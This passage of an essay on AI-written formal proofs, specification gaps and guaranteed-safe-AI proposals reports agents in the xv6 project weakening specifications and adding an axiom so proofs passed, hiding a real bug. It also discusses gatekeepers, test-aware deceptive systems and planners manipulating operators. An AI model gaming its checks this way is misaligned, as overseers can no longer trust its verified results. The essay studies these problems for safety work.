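- Ten agents built Radix, a small programming language with five proved optimisations, in a weekend. It has 52 theorems and about 7,400 lines of Lean, and de Moura (2026), in *Lean for AI, AI for Lean*, reports that he wrote none of them.
- Claude Code wrote all the code and proofs of the Axon compiler, which *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (2026) describes.
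- Agents wrote and proved the Lean version of the compression library zlib that kirancodes tested, finding faults only outside the proved code.

### Stating what people want

In all these projects, somebody had to decide what to prove. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses the term "intent gap" for the distance between what a user means and what a program does. The paper's first example is a request to remove the duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a program could return 1, 2, 3, 4, keeping one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, dropping every number that occurs more than once. Both readings of the request are reasonable, and each can be written as a formal specification that a program provably meets.

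Lahiri's central point is that a specification has no independent test of correctness apart from the user. A program can be wrong relative to its specification, but a specification can be wrong only relative to what somebody wants. He proposes two measures that use examples of correct behaviour, each an input *i* with a correct output *o*:

- A specification S is *sound* on the examples if S(*i*, *o*) is true for every one of them, so it doesn't reject correct results.
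- It is *complete* to the extent that S(*i*, *o*′) is false when somebody replaces *o* with a wrong output *o*′.

GPT-4 wrote a specification for a function that finds the common elements of two lists. The specification required every element of the result to be in both lists, and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers had rated it as strong, but an empty result always satisfies it. It should also have required the result to include every element that is in both lists. An automatic completeness test caught the mistake.

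These measures are only as good as the examples, which have to come from someone who knows the right answers. A system called TiCoder gets them from the user. It has a model write several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and shows the user a possible answer to accept or reject. For example, it might show 2, 2 as the common elements of 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3. If the user rejects that answer, repeated elements should count only once. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used short functions, and Lahiri lists larger systems, with many interacting parts and changing requirements, as an open problem.

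### Passing the checker with a weak specification

A weak specification makes the proof easier. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* notes that a more complete specification can lower a model's success rate, because there is more to prove. Scoring a model only on whether the checker accepts its work therefore rewards it for writing weak specifications.

Vempaty and colleagues measured how often Dafny accepts programs without checking that their results are correct. They had Opus 4.7 follow a published method for writing Python by way of Dafny. On a standard set of programming problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the results. But 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no statement about what the result should be, so Dafny had checked only things like whether the program always stops. Just 1.9% referred to a condition defined in the specification. The researchers don't consider this cheating,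 because the model copied the form of the example in its prompt, which also lacked a statement about the result. They blame the practice of reporting "verified" as a single number.

One system requires every program to refer to the specification, but about 11% of its proved programs in one benchmark and 15% in another still failed hidden tests. This can happen when the specification is too weak. For example, if the specification for "the maximum of a list" requires only that the result isn't negative, a program that always returns 0 is provably correct.

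Ma and colleagues had language models attack the specifications that Opus 4.8 wrote for the bug reports, and 56% survived. Most of the others covered only part of the required behaviour. For a bug that cut off the edges of a histogram, the correct specification requires that a box contain every point of the drawing and that each side of the box touch a point. Without the second requirement, a box a thousand times too large would satisfy the specification.

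Some agents changed what they were supposed to prove. Early in the xv6 project, specifications and proofs were in the same files, and agents often weakened a function's specification to make its proof easier, sometimes until it no longer constrained the function at all. One agent that couldn't finish a proof about the file system edited the kernel and added an axiom, which hid a real bug that the agent hadn't noticed. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked near the end whether all the work was complete, an agent answered that the theorem about surviving crashes was vacuous because it assumed that the machine starts with a fresh disk after every reboot. An agent had recorded this earlier in a long design document, which nobody had read in full.

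They responded by putting each specification in a separate file and telling the agents not to change those files. An automatic job also lists every axiom that the main theorem uses. The main theorem helps a great deal, because its proof combines the proofs of the individual functions. If an agent weakens the specification of a function that the rest of the kernel relies on, the proof of the main theorem fails. People still have to read the main theorem, because this protection doesn't cover it.

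The SPARK programmer built similar defences into the test software. The software rejects programs that switch off the prover or make it assume what it should prove. It also rejects any program that gives the prover nothing to check, a mistake the programmer had once made.

These cases don't show whether a model meant to deceive anyone. The search for a robot's strategy in the maze produced similar results without any intentions. Unlike a synthesis tool, which has to use the formula it is given, a language model with access to the files can rewrite the formula.

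### What the search needs to know about the world

A sorting routine's specification is that the output contains the same items as the input, in order. A model can find a program and a proof that it meets this specification without information about its users. Different programs can meet the same specification, and in *Vero*, agents sometimes replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler one that also met the specification. The simpler program may be slower, and a specification that covers only the items and their order sets no limit on running time.

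A program that controls access to a hospital's medical records might have to show a record only to doctors who are treating the patient. Amazon already uses Lean to verify Cedar, a general engine for rules of this kind. Once the rule is fixed, the model's task is much the same as before. "Doctor" and "treating" are symbols, and the proof would be equally valid if they stood for librarians and shelving, but the accepted program will control what real people can see.

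If an AI also drafts the rule, it has to choose between versions with different effects. Letting any doctor in the hospital open a patient's record helps in an emergency at night, but it also lets curious staff look up their neighbours. Allowing only the patient's own doctors reduces this snooping but can hinder emergency care. To choose well, the AI has to predict what people will do under each rule, so R, the part of a planner that predicts results, has to include patients and emergencies. In a payment system, "the total in all accounts never changes" is an excellent rule, but a program that moves everyone's savings into one account also obeys it, so someone has to think of that theft to exclude it.

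An AI can also choose a specification without considering its effects. The first theorem about the Lean version of zlib covered only data smaller than a gigabyte. De Moura explains that the agent picked this limit because it was enough to finish the proof, and that a human engineer would probably have removed it. In the hospital example, an AI that picked the rule that was easier to prove would still be deciding who sees the records, but it would not be planning over outcomes, because it would not use the predicted effects to choose.

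### Whom people have to trust

Many researchers see proof checking as a way to accept work from untrusted authors. Paradigm, an investment firm, is building a verified compiler for Solidity, a language for blockchain programs, and invites contributions from strangers and their AI systems. *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* explains that contributors need no reputation because the proof checker can verify what they send. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then director of the Safeguarded AI programme, argues that a model trained on tests can learn to pass only those tests, whereas a proof has to cover every case.

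The Axon compiler's developer goes further and says the proofs make it unnecessary to examine the verified code. When the abstract appeared on a compiler mailing list, the moderator called the idea that the proofs leave nothing to test "a wee bit aggressive".

Sceptics argue that people still have to trust the specification, which can be hard to read. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that a full cryptographic protocol can require people to audit a thousand lines of Lean, although this was still much easier than checking every argument in the original paper. Metz, in *After reinventing maths, can AI fix software bugs?*, adds that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use a program. An encryption routine could return the right output every time and still reveal its secret key if its running time depends on the key. A proof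 can rule this out only if someone included timing in the specification. The checker can also fail, as Lean did with the bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Moving trust to the specification is still a large gain when the specification is much shorter and clearer than the program and its proof. The statement about "echo hello world" is easier to judge than 1.6 million lines of Rocq, even if the reader must also judge its definitions and the hardware model. The gain is smaller for a hospital's access rules, where the program may be simple and the hard part is mostly deciding what the rules should be. There may be no gain if the AI that writes the program also writes the specification and nobody reads either.

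De Moura suggests making specifications easier to read by having a person and an AI first write a slow program that is obviously correct. The AI then writes a fast one and proves that the two always give the same result. To find the largest number in a list, for example, the slow program could compare every number with every other. Succinct made its audit easier by having Claude set each Lean theorem beside its English version. Reviewers then compared the two line by line.

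## Safety guarantees relative to a model of the world

A specification for a sorting routine covers only its input and output lists. People who worry about powerful AI also want guarantees about the effects of an AI's outputs, for example that nobody gets hurt. Stating such a guarantee formally requires a world model, a formal model of how those outputs affect the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the 2024 paper that argued for bounded specifications, is the most detailed plan for guarantees of this kind. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

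Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't give enough confidence in the safety of a dangerous system. Experts evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users bypassed its safeguards within a day of its release. A deceptive system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. They prefer the approach of civil engineering, where better theory made bridges safer. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the failure rate later fell below 0.4% per decade.

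### Outcomes and outputs

The rule "whenever the reading is above 7, the pump is off" constrains only a controller's inputs and outputs. Controller B still satisfied it when the readings arrived a minute late, but the tank rose to 11 litres. The rule "the level never exceeds 9" is about an outcome, so proving it requires a description of the tank, the users and the sensor.

For an AI that gives advice or runs machinery, most of what people care about is of the second kind. Whether a piece of advice is harmful depends on who reads it and what they do next. David Dalrymple's original thesis (2024) for the Safeguarded AI programme gives an example of a specification for physical safety:

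P(somebody is harmed if the AI acts, and would not have been harmed if it did nothing) < 10⁻⁴.

The comparison keeps everything else the same, including the weather and other chance events. A world model therefore has to predict two futures, one with the AI's actions and one without. An AI that stands by while someone drowns doesn't violate the requirement as worded, a consequence that some people would reject.

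Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system as a combination of four things:

- a policy *π*, the rule by which the AI chooses actions from what it has observed;
- a world model *m*, which takes a state and an action and returns the possible probability distributions over what happens next;
- a safety specification *ψ*, which gives each policy and model a number *ψ*(*π*, *m*) between 0 and 1;
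- a verifier, which calculates or bounds that number.

The number might be the probability that nobody is harmed, and the system qualifies if the number falls in an acceptable range. Ideally, the public would decide collectively which range is acceptable. The world model may return several distributions because people often can't put probabilities on what will happen. The model of the tank, for instance, allows draws of 0, 1 or 2 litres without giving the chance of each, so a proof has to cover them all.

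### Levels of assurance

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The three columns are separate scales, so level 3 in one does not correspond to level 3 in another.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none, only assumptions implicit in the training data | none | no quantitative guarantee |
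| 1 | a trained black-box simulator | human judges assess the system | improvised tests |
| 2 | a machine-learned source of causal models, tested against models people have made | rules in ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | a standard set of tests |
| 3 | causal models that human experts have fully audited | hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | tests with randomly varied details |
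| 4 | models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | logical rules in which neural networks define some of the concepts | an automatic search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | none, because the specification covers all possible worlds | rules that AI assembles from parts audited by people | the same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | a search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
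| 7 | | everything people might want, in every context | levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | level 7, with a known bound on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | a sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | the same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" calls for a verifier at level 8 or above. For a formal proof, level 9 is enough, because people don't have to read the proof if they understand the small program that checks it. Levels 0 and 5 of the world-model scale look alike because neither has written assumptions, but at level 5 the guarantee doesn't need them. One system can use models at different levels, such as a very strong model of its own sensors and a weaker one of the society around it.

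Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers, but Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that this will work for an economy or an ecosystem. One of their suggestions is to have language models write the world model as a probabilistic program, which people can read and run. Another is to learn it from data while keeping many competing theories, each weighted by how well it explains the evidence. Ordinary machine learning often keeps only one theory and then makes confident but wrong predictions in new situations. A system that keeps several theories can detect when they predict different outcomes for a proposed action and treat that action as risky. Calculating the weights exactly takes far too long, so the system has to approximate them.

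### What a proof is worth if the model may be wrong

In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues work out how much confidence a proof deserves when its world model may be wrong. Suppose the proof covers *n* steps, and the chance that the model goes wrong at any step is at most *ε*, given that it has been right so far. It is right at the first step with probability at least 1 − *ε*, at the first two with probability at least (1 − *ε*)², and so on. A policy that is certain to be safe in the model is therefore safe in the real world with probability at least

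(1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

If *ε* = 0.001 and *n* = 1000, this is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, about 0.37. A model that is right 99.9% of the time at each step supports only a 37% guarantee over a thousand steps. A controller that acts once a minute takes that many steps in less than 17 hours. For a 99% guarantee over a year, *ε* would have to be about one in 52 million.

This is a worst case, because it counts every error in the model as a disaster. Controller A kept the tank within its limits even though the model was wrong about the sensor the whole time. The tank also shows that *ε* is hard to estimate. The model was permanently wrong about how the sensor works, which is different from an error with a small chance of occurring each minute, and testing the model on a tank with a fast sensor would never have revealed the mistake.

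The estimate also has to hold for the policy that the search selects. Suppose engineers find that a model is wrong once in a thousand steps of ordinary operation. A search through millions of policies for the best performer may favour a policy because the model overestimates its performance. That policy could steer the system into situations where the model is wrong far more often.

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want run-time monitoring and a trustworthy backup system. People can also approve a system for a limited time and require a new proof before it continues. A run of ten steps with *ε* = 0.001 has a bound of 0.99. But a hundred such runs add up to a thousand steps, so the pauses help only if somebody uses them to check and correct the model.

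### Who proposes, who checks and who selects

Dalrymple's thesis describes a gatekeeper, a mechanism that lets an AI's output take effect only if it comes with an adequate guarantee. Older proposals for containing AI mostly restricted its channels to the outside world, for example by letting it answer only yes or no. A gatekeeper can let through a complicated output, such as the controller for a power grid, if the proof is good. The thesis divides the work between AI systems and people:

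| Item | Who proposes it | Who checks or decides |
|---|---|---|
| World model | AI of roughly human ability, working with experts, papers and data | people, who review every change |
| Safety specification | AI of roughly human ability, in dialogue with people | people, who also deliberate about acceptable risks |
| Controller | a training process, possibly using strongly superhuman AI | the proof checker |
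| Proof | AI, possibly strongly superhuman | the proof checker |
| Deployment | | groups of stakeholders, who make a go/no-go decision |

The strongest AI systems work only on tasks whose results a small, trusted program can check. Weaker systems help with the world model and the specification, which no program can fully check.

The proof checker accepts or rejects a controller but doesn't compare it with other acceptable ones. That selection happens earlier, during training, which adjusts the controller until it does its task well and is easy to verify. People see a proof only for that controller. They can reject it, but they may not know there was an alternative.

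A gatekeeper can also work while a system is running. In a design that the thesis cites, before each action a verifier must prove that a backup controller could still bring the system to safety afterwards. If the proof fails or takes too long, the backup takes over. On the tank with immediate readings, such a gatekeeper would have to intervene only below 3 litres or above 7. Between those levels either pump setting is safe, so the unproved controller would always choose the setting.

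### A harmless prover and a climate agent

Verification takes a great deal of expert labour, and Dalrymple and colleagues want AI to do most of it. They argue that an AI could be very good at this without being dangerous. Their example is an agent that can only interact with a theorem prover and add formal facts to a library, so it would never have an opportunity to take an action with much effect on the world. It would be trained only on mathematics and computer science, so it would know little about anything else, which would limit its potential to seek power.

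They list climate change among the problems that guaranteed safe AI might solve. They propose a "climate agent" that would use a model of how the climate responds to different interventions to devise geoengineering schemes. These schemes would verifiably stabilise the climate without harming ecosystems.

In the paper, the prover is part of the verifier, while the climate agent is a separate AI whose output needs a proof, so there is no contradiction in calling the prover harmless and the agent useful. But the reasons for thinking the prover harmless become weaker once it does its intended job. To prove anything about a geoengineering scheme, it needs the climate model among its axioms. This gives it a detailed description of how interventions change the planet, regardless of what its training left out.

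The restriction to formal facts also does less than it seems to. Somebody could give the prover the climate model and ask for a proof of this statement:

there is an intervention *p* such that, for every climate behaviour *e* that the model allows, Stable(*p*, *e*).

This statement has the same form as the theorem about the water tank's controller. If the proof is constructive, it contains a geoengineering scheme as its witness, just as the proofs in Cordell Green's 1960s work contained robot plans. The prover has only added one more fact to its library, but in doing so it has selected a plan for changing the climate and made it available to people. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves note that automated planners can act as "self-verifying AI systems", because their plans are guaranteed to reach the goal safely.

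Limits on what the prover may do still prevent it from carrying out the scheme, and people can reject the scheme. Both are real safeguards, but neither comes from the subject of the theorem, which in this case is the whole planet.

### Provably safe systems

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the paper, had already made a more sweeping proposal in *Provably safe systems* (2023). No AI, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible, so they propose building proofs into the software and machines that a hostile AI might try to use.

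The basic component is proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula introduced in the 1990s. A program comes with a proof that it obeys certain rules, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend this to hardware, with chips that can't run a program without such a proof and devices that follow "provable contracts". Secure hardware would check the rules in these contracts before allowing a physical action.

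Tegmark and Omohundro describe how this could stop terrorists who want to use AI to make and spread a virus. Biochemistry AI would release a design only with a proof that it is safe for people. DNA synthesis machines would require another proof before making the virus, and drones would require one before flying. AI chips would run only certified programs. An attack would have to get past all of these checks. Tegmark and Omohundro would apply the approach first to nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then to AI chips and the factories that make them.

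They divide the production of proof-carrying code into four tasks: discovering the necessary knowledge, writing the specification, writing the program and proving that the program meets the specification. They would let AI do all of these except writing the specification, which they say people should control with AI's help. They also say AI must not write the proof checker. A checker can be very small, and they mention one for ordinary mathematics that takes 300 lines of Python.

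They don't expect the final programs to be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Instead, AI would study a trained network, work out what it has learned and rewrite that as ordinary code. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a small demonstration. A network had learned to add numbers, and an automatic tool turned its method into a Python program. His team then proved in Dafny that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Addition is a very easy case, since everyone already knows what a correct program should do. Dalrymple and colleagues would also accept a neural network as the final program if somebody can prove enough about it.

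Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach the only path to controllable AGI, meaning AI with broadly human abilities or better. Their argument uses Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every situation the axioms allow has a proof. If a safety property has no proof, they conclude, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find it. But the violation may occur only in situations that the axioms allow and the real system does not. If the axioms leave out a tank's float switch, for example, there may be no proof that the tank is safe even though it is. A proof may also exist but be too long for anyone to find. A failed search for a proof is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the system has a weakness.

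Their forecast about proof search has held up well. In 2023 they conceded that AI couldn't yet verify large programs but expected that it soon would. Three years later, Claude agents proved a theorem about an entire small operating system. Most objections concern the other parts of the plan.

### Objections and replies

Proofs about software in physical machines usually cover only a small part of what can go wrong. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in its software, but they proved nothing about the landing itself, or even about whether a broken transistor might stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk. Dickson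 also points out that self-driving cars still don't come with a proof that they won't crash, despite enormous investment.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Engineers can include their uncertainty in the model, which makes the guarantee weaker but a better reflection of what they know. This is a good answer to anyone who would rely on tests instead, because tests have assumptions too. But the explicit assumptions may still be false, and people may trust a system because of a number such as 10⁻⁴ when they would otherwise have watched it closely.

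They also argue that an AI could be a serious danger only if it could make complicated plans and carry them out reliably, and that if it can predict the world well enough to do that, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But an AI with a harmful plan needs to predict only what matters to that plan, while a safety guarantee needs a model that covers every way the AI could cause the harm.

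Critics are most sceptical about biology. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people requires simulating the human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The model would also need data about its starting state. Google scientists who mapped a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the AI researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that proposals of this kind would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

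A reader of Dickson's essay objected that he had attacked a much more ambitious plan than the one Dalrymple and colleagues proposed. The reader is right about one of their examples, a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens, because the machine could compare each order with a list without simulating anybody. But the same paper also proposes an AI that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a bound. Dickson's objection applies to that proposal, because it needs a model of how molecules cause disease. A list is much easier to verify, but it doesn't protect against unlisted viruses.

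A better way to handle uncertain starting data is to prove the guarantee for every plausible starting point, as the theorem about the tank does for every level from 1 to 9. In the thesis, Dalrymple asks for guarantees of this form. But a larger set of starting points includes more ways to fail, so the proof is harder to find and may not exist.

Human behaviour raises the same difficulty more severely. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of people can be both readable and highly accurate, because an accurate one would itself be an AI with human-level abilities. They suggest listing what people might do instead of predicting what they will do. This works well for machines with a few kinds of user. Dickson points out that a chatbot's modeller can't know who will read an answer or where they might post it. If the model lets readers do anything at all, almost any sentence could lead to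 harm, and no useful chatbot can be proved safe. The tank's engineers had the same problem when they allowed users to draw 3 litres every minute and found that no controller could cope.

Harm is also hard to define, and people disagree about borderline cases. The paper's best reply is that a whole system can be easier to specify than its parts. "The car doesn't hit anything" is fairly easy to write down, whereas nobody has a formal definition of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. Where the whole system is also hard to specify, a neural network could learn the concept from examples and appear in the specification as a predicate, as at level 4 on the paper's scale. The proof would then show that the AI avoids whatever the network classifies as harm.

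Even a correct specification may be too long for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help, for example by criticising a draft or finding cases in which two drafts give different answers. Checking such a case is much easier than reading a thousand pages of formulas. But reviewers then depend on the AI to show them the right cases, and they can also overlook what it reports, as the xv6 developers did for a time with a serious gap that an agent had written down.

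Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software but doesn't see it as a substitute for making AI itself safe. He thinks anyone who used it instead of generally capable AI would lose out to competitors. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the cost to fall, since developers could reuse a good specification and good verification tools for each new system. They add that rivals who don't trust each other can still check each other's proofs, much as countries inspect each other's nuclear sites under a treaty. That would help companies or governments that already want an agreement to keep it.

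### Safeguarded AI from 2024 to 2026

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put £59 million into an attempt to build a gatekeeper. Dalrymple's thesis for the programme called for AI that runs a real operation, such as balancing an electricity grid, better and more reliably than existing methods and with a quantitative guarantee. Full deployment in that operation would have to be worth billions of pounds.

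Dalrymple hoped that a success would also change the incentives of the people building AI. In a simplified mathematical model of his, governments and companies agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with such guarantees. If this path led to safety within 15 years and gave them more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI in the meantime, none of them would gain by leaving the agreement while the others kept to it.

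The programme had three parts: tools, machine learning and applications. ARIA funded 22 theory projects to develop languages for world models, specifications and proofs. It planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation to train AI to use these languages. It also funded nine teams across the UK to work on applications, two of them led by Oxford researchers, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

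ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part in late 2025, shortly before applications for the £18 million were due to close. In an interview ARIA published on November 28, Dalrymple said every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought ordinary commercial models would soon have most of the skills the programme had meant to pay for, and that he would probably not have selected any of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping it immediately, and ARIA agreed.

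Soon afterwards, ARIA dropped a second round of funding for applications to physical systems such as power grids, though it let existing projects finish. The original plan had assumed that developers might keep dangerous models off the open market, so that a gatekeeper could become the safe way to use them, but ARIA concluded that events had disproved this. A gatekeeper protects people only from AI that has to pass through it, and users could already get powerful models directly. Tegmark and Omohundro's answer would be chips that run only proved programs, but that requires the world's chip makers to cooperate.

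Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director, and Dalrymple became its technical adviser. In her new thesis, from May 2026, Ammann moves the £18 million to the tools. She writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI. It still includes work on world models, but its first applications are in cybersecurity, where AI attacks make the need urgent and HACMS had already shown that proofs can help.

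The tools are meant for large numbers of AI agents working at once. A planned database would store a theorem only if it comes with a valid proof, so that agents can build on each other's results without trusting each other. Other tools would help people review what the agents produce. One of Ammann's open questions is how well AI developers can keep their models steerable until 2030. The programme doesn't require blind trust in the agents, but an unreliable agent would be much less useful.

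ARIA (2026) argued in its call for cybersecurity proposals that proofs can eliminate whole classes of attack, so defenders could concentrate on the rest. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, ARIA's account of the plan, put the budget at £20 million and asked whether AI and formal methods could support an effort on the scale of the Y2K repairs. ARIA has since given £22 million to eight projects, whose targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

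A further call, open on a rolling basis, funds production-grade components with machine-checked proofs of their main security properties. According to ARIA, teams will work in eight-week sprints, and a separate red team will attack each verified system. Innovate UK Business Connect's notice for applicants, *ARIA*, lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team and a deadline of October 31, 2026. The programme ends in late 2027.

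Some of the earlier work on physical systems has continued. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of how those chains operate, and is now developing tools with industrial partners. This is the kind of world model envisioned in the original thesis, but much work remains before an AI could run a supply chain under a proved limit on risk.

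Researchers have shown that most of the gatekeeper's technical parts work separately. AI can write very large proofs about software, small programs can check them, and researchers can produce certificates for neural controllers of machines with a few state variables. No one appears to have combined these parts for something as complicated as a national power grid, with a world model that AI drafted and people audited. The new cybersecurity projects will seriously test the proofs, but their world models mainly have to describe computers and what an attacker can do to them. They don't need to predict how a virus would affect a patient, or what millions of people will do with a chatbot's answer.

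## Whether proving theorems about the world is planning

A prover that finds a geoengineering scheme does not carry it out and may never receive any information about the climate. One could say that it has only proved a theorem, or that it has planned a change to the planet. Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about a similar case in September 2021, three days after discussing theorem provers.

### Planners for hypothetical situations

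Ngo asked whether a system could make much better plans than people do without being an agent, for example by only writing its plans down for people to read. Yudkowsky asked what standard the system would use to select those plans. He said that if a superintelligent AI designs tiny machines as DNA strings, it makes no obvious difference to safety whether the AI sends the strings to a laboratory itself or a person retypes them into an email.

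Ngo then compared planning with sight. He suggested that a planning system might not need to choose plans based on their consequences, just as the part of the brain that recognises objects doesn't choose what to recognise that way. Yudkowsky answered that this was like asking for "nonwet water". A plan is a path to some outcome, so anything that reliably produces good plans is selecting for outcomes, even if it is a time machine with no mind.

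Ngo's next version was harder to dismiss. Suppose a system plans how to reach a given goal from a given situation, and someone gives it a hypothetical situation. The plan would work if the situation were real, but the system isn't trying to bring anything about in its actual situation. Ngo thought this made it different from an agent that pursues goals directly.

Yudkowsky agreed that people could in principle build such a system, and that it would be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. He had several reservations:

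- Training might not produce it. Evolution selected people for having descendants and got people who want many other things. In the same way, training on hypothetical problems could produce a system that cares about more than hypothetical problems.
- A plan that would kill or corrupt its readers in the hypothetical situation might do the same to its actual readers.
- Somebody could enter the actual world as the "hypothetical" situation. The system would then be the dangerous planner that people had worried about, with no change inside it. The source of the danger, he said, was "the structure of planning".

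Nate Soares, who moderated the debate, expected some listeners to object that describing a plan is different from carrying it out. Yudkowsky agreed that they differ but said that a single command outside the planner could remove the difference.

Ngo thought that training could still make a large difference. If a system is allowed to output only a short, general description of a plan, it might spend 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on how to manipulate the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that an AI that designs nanotechnology and spends 1% of its time on how to kill its operators is lethal. He also did not think short outputs were safe in themselves. A program that prints "go save the world" is harmless because it took no understanding to produce, but a short plan that would work might require a great deal of understanding of the world, and he thought the danger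 lay in that understanding.

The program that synthesises a controller for the tank fits Ngo's description well. It takes an equation and some limits, and it works just as well for a tank that nobody has built. Yudkowsky's worry about training doesn't apply, because the program follows a fixed algorithm. His worry about the readers hardly applies either, because the equation contains no people. He described an intermediate kind of system, which reasons about causes and effects in "only this one preprogrammed domain" and keeps that reasoning separate from everything else. But his last reservation applies in full, because an engineer only has to type in a real tank's numbers to get a controller for it.

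### A theorem that would save the world

Yudkowsky had said he would change his research at once if he knew of a theorem whose proof could save the world. In early 2022, an anonymous reader suggested a candidate in a public discussion of the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* debates.

The reader had in mind a part of alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue what its makers intend. Training can produce a system that pursues something other than its training objective. Perhaps a prover could find a method of optimisation that is free of this fault, by proving a theorem of the form

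there is an *f* such that P(*f*),

where *f* is a method for choosing actions, and P might require that *f* never creates other optimisers that defeat its objective. A constructive proof would supply the method, as Green's proofs supplied plans. The reader thought this search would be safe because it wouldn't need to know anything about the universe or about people.

Yudkowsky replied that if people could state such a theorem, they would be much closer to survival than they are. Soares explained the difficulty by asking what P should say. The method *f* has the type

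(A → O) → A,

which means that it takes a description of the outcome O of each action A, and returns an action. For example, suppose the tank is at 8 litres and nobody is drawing water. The description is "on leads to 10, off leads to 8", and a good *f* returns "off".

If P requires *f* to return the best action, the theorem is true but useless, because everyone already knows that trying every action and keeping the best would do this. A theorem about a method that runs in limited computing time would be more interesting. But the method would still need a correct description of what each action leads to, and Soares argued that producing this description is most of the work. Nobody knows the exact laws of the universe, and a planner would need a coarser description even if we did. Somebody would still have to work out the consequences of each action and judge how good they are. He thought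 that people who could do all this would have solved alignment and much of the problem of building capable AI. They could probably then describe a safe system directly, without having a prover search for one.

The reader had also asked whether the problem was that nobody can state the theorem, that its proof wouldn't help, or that the search for a proof is dangerous. According to another reply in the thread, the problem is that nobody can state the theorem, and the danger of the search is minor by comparison. In the reply's example, an AI has to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate, inventing and building all the technology this requires without destroying the world. Anyone who can state a theorem that the AI will do this has, according to the reply, done 250% of the work of aligning an AGI.

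In the notation of the tank, the theorem might begin like this:

there is a course of action *a* such that, for every behaviour *e* of the world, Strawberries(*a*, *e*) and not Destroyed(*a*, *e*).

That line needs a definition of "Destroyed" that covers every catastrophe a new technology might cause, and a model that predicts what each possible invention would do. The tank's engineer could skip both because the pump has two settings and only the water's level matters. The reader conceded that the kind of proof they had in mind might give an AI that definitely produces the strawberries, "almost certainly while destroying the world".

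These replies are convincing about open-ended tasks but much less so about narrow ones. The ACAS X researchers wrote down a model of two aircraft and a definition of a near collision without solving alignment, and their theorem was useful. Soares allowed that some decisive, world-saving action might depend on a simple mathematical question, but he had heard of nobody who had a candidate. AI provers have improved enormously since 2022, but this does little to weaken his argument, because even a very capable prover can't start on the strawberry theorem until somebody has stated it.

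### The same computation without a tank

Consider a board game with a counter on a track numbered 1 to 9. In each round, the first player moves the counter forward by 0 or 2 squares, and the second player then moves it back by 0, 1 or 2. The first player loses if the counter is off the track at the end of a round. A synthesis tool could find a winning strategy from the equation *x*′ = *x* + *u* − *d* and the limits 1 and 9. The tank has the same equation and limits, so the tool would go through the same steps and return the same table of safe moves.

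Nothing inside the tool differs between solving the game and solving the tank. Since it can't be aiming at anything to do with water when it solves the game, it can't be when it solves the tank either. This seems to me the best argument that a prover isn't pursuing outcomes even when its theorem is about a machine.

The tool has no goal that depends on what happens to the tank, so it has no reason to mislead the engineer about the result.

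Nothing about effects follows from the argument. The search rejected pumping at 8 litres because the model predicts that the tank would then reach 10 litres if nobody draws any water. If the engineer installs the controller, the pump will stay off at 8 litres, and the water level in a real tank will be the result of a program comparing predicted effects. Yudkowsky could also argue that, because the two computations are the same, the program that solves the game is already a planner for the tank.

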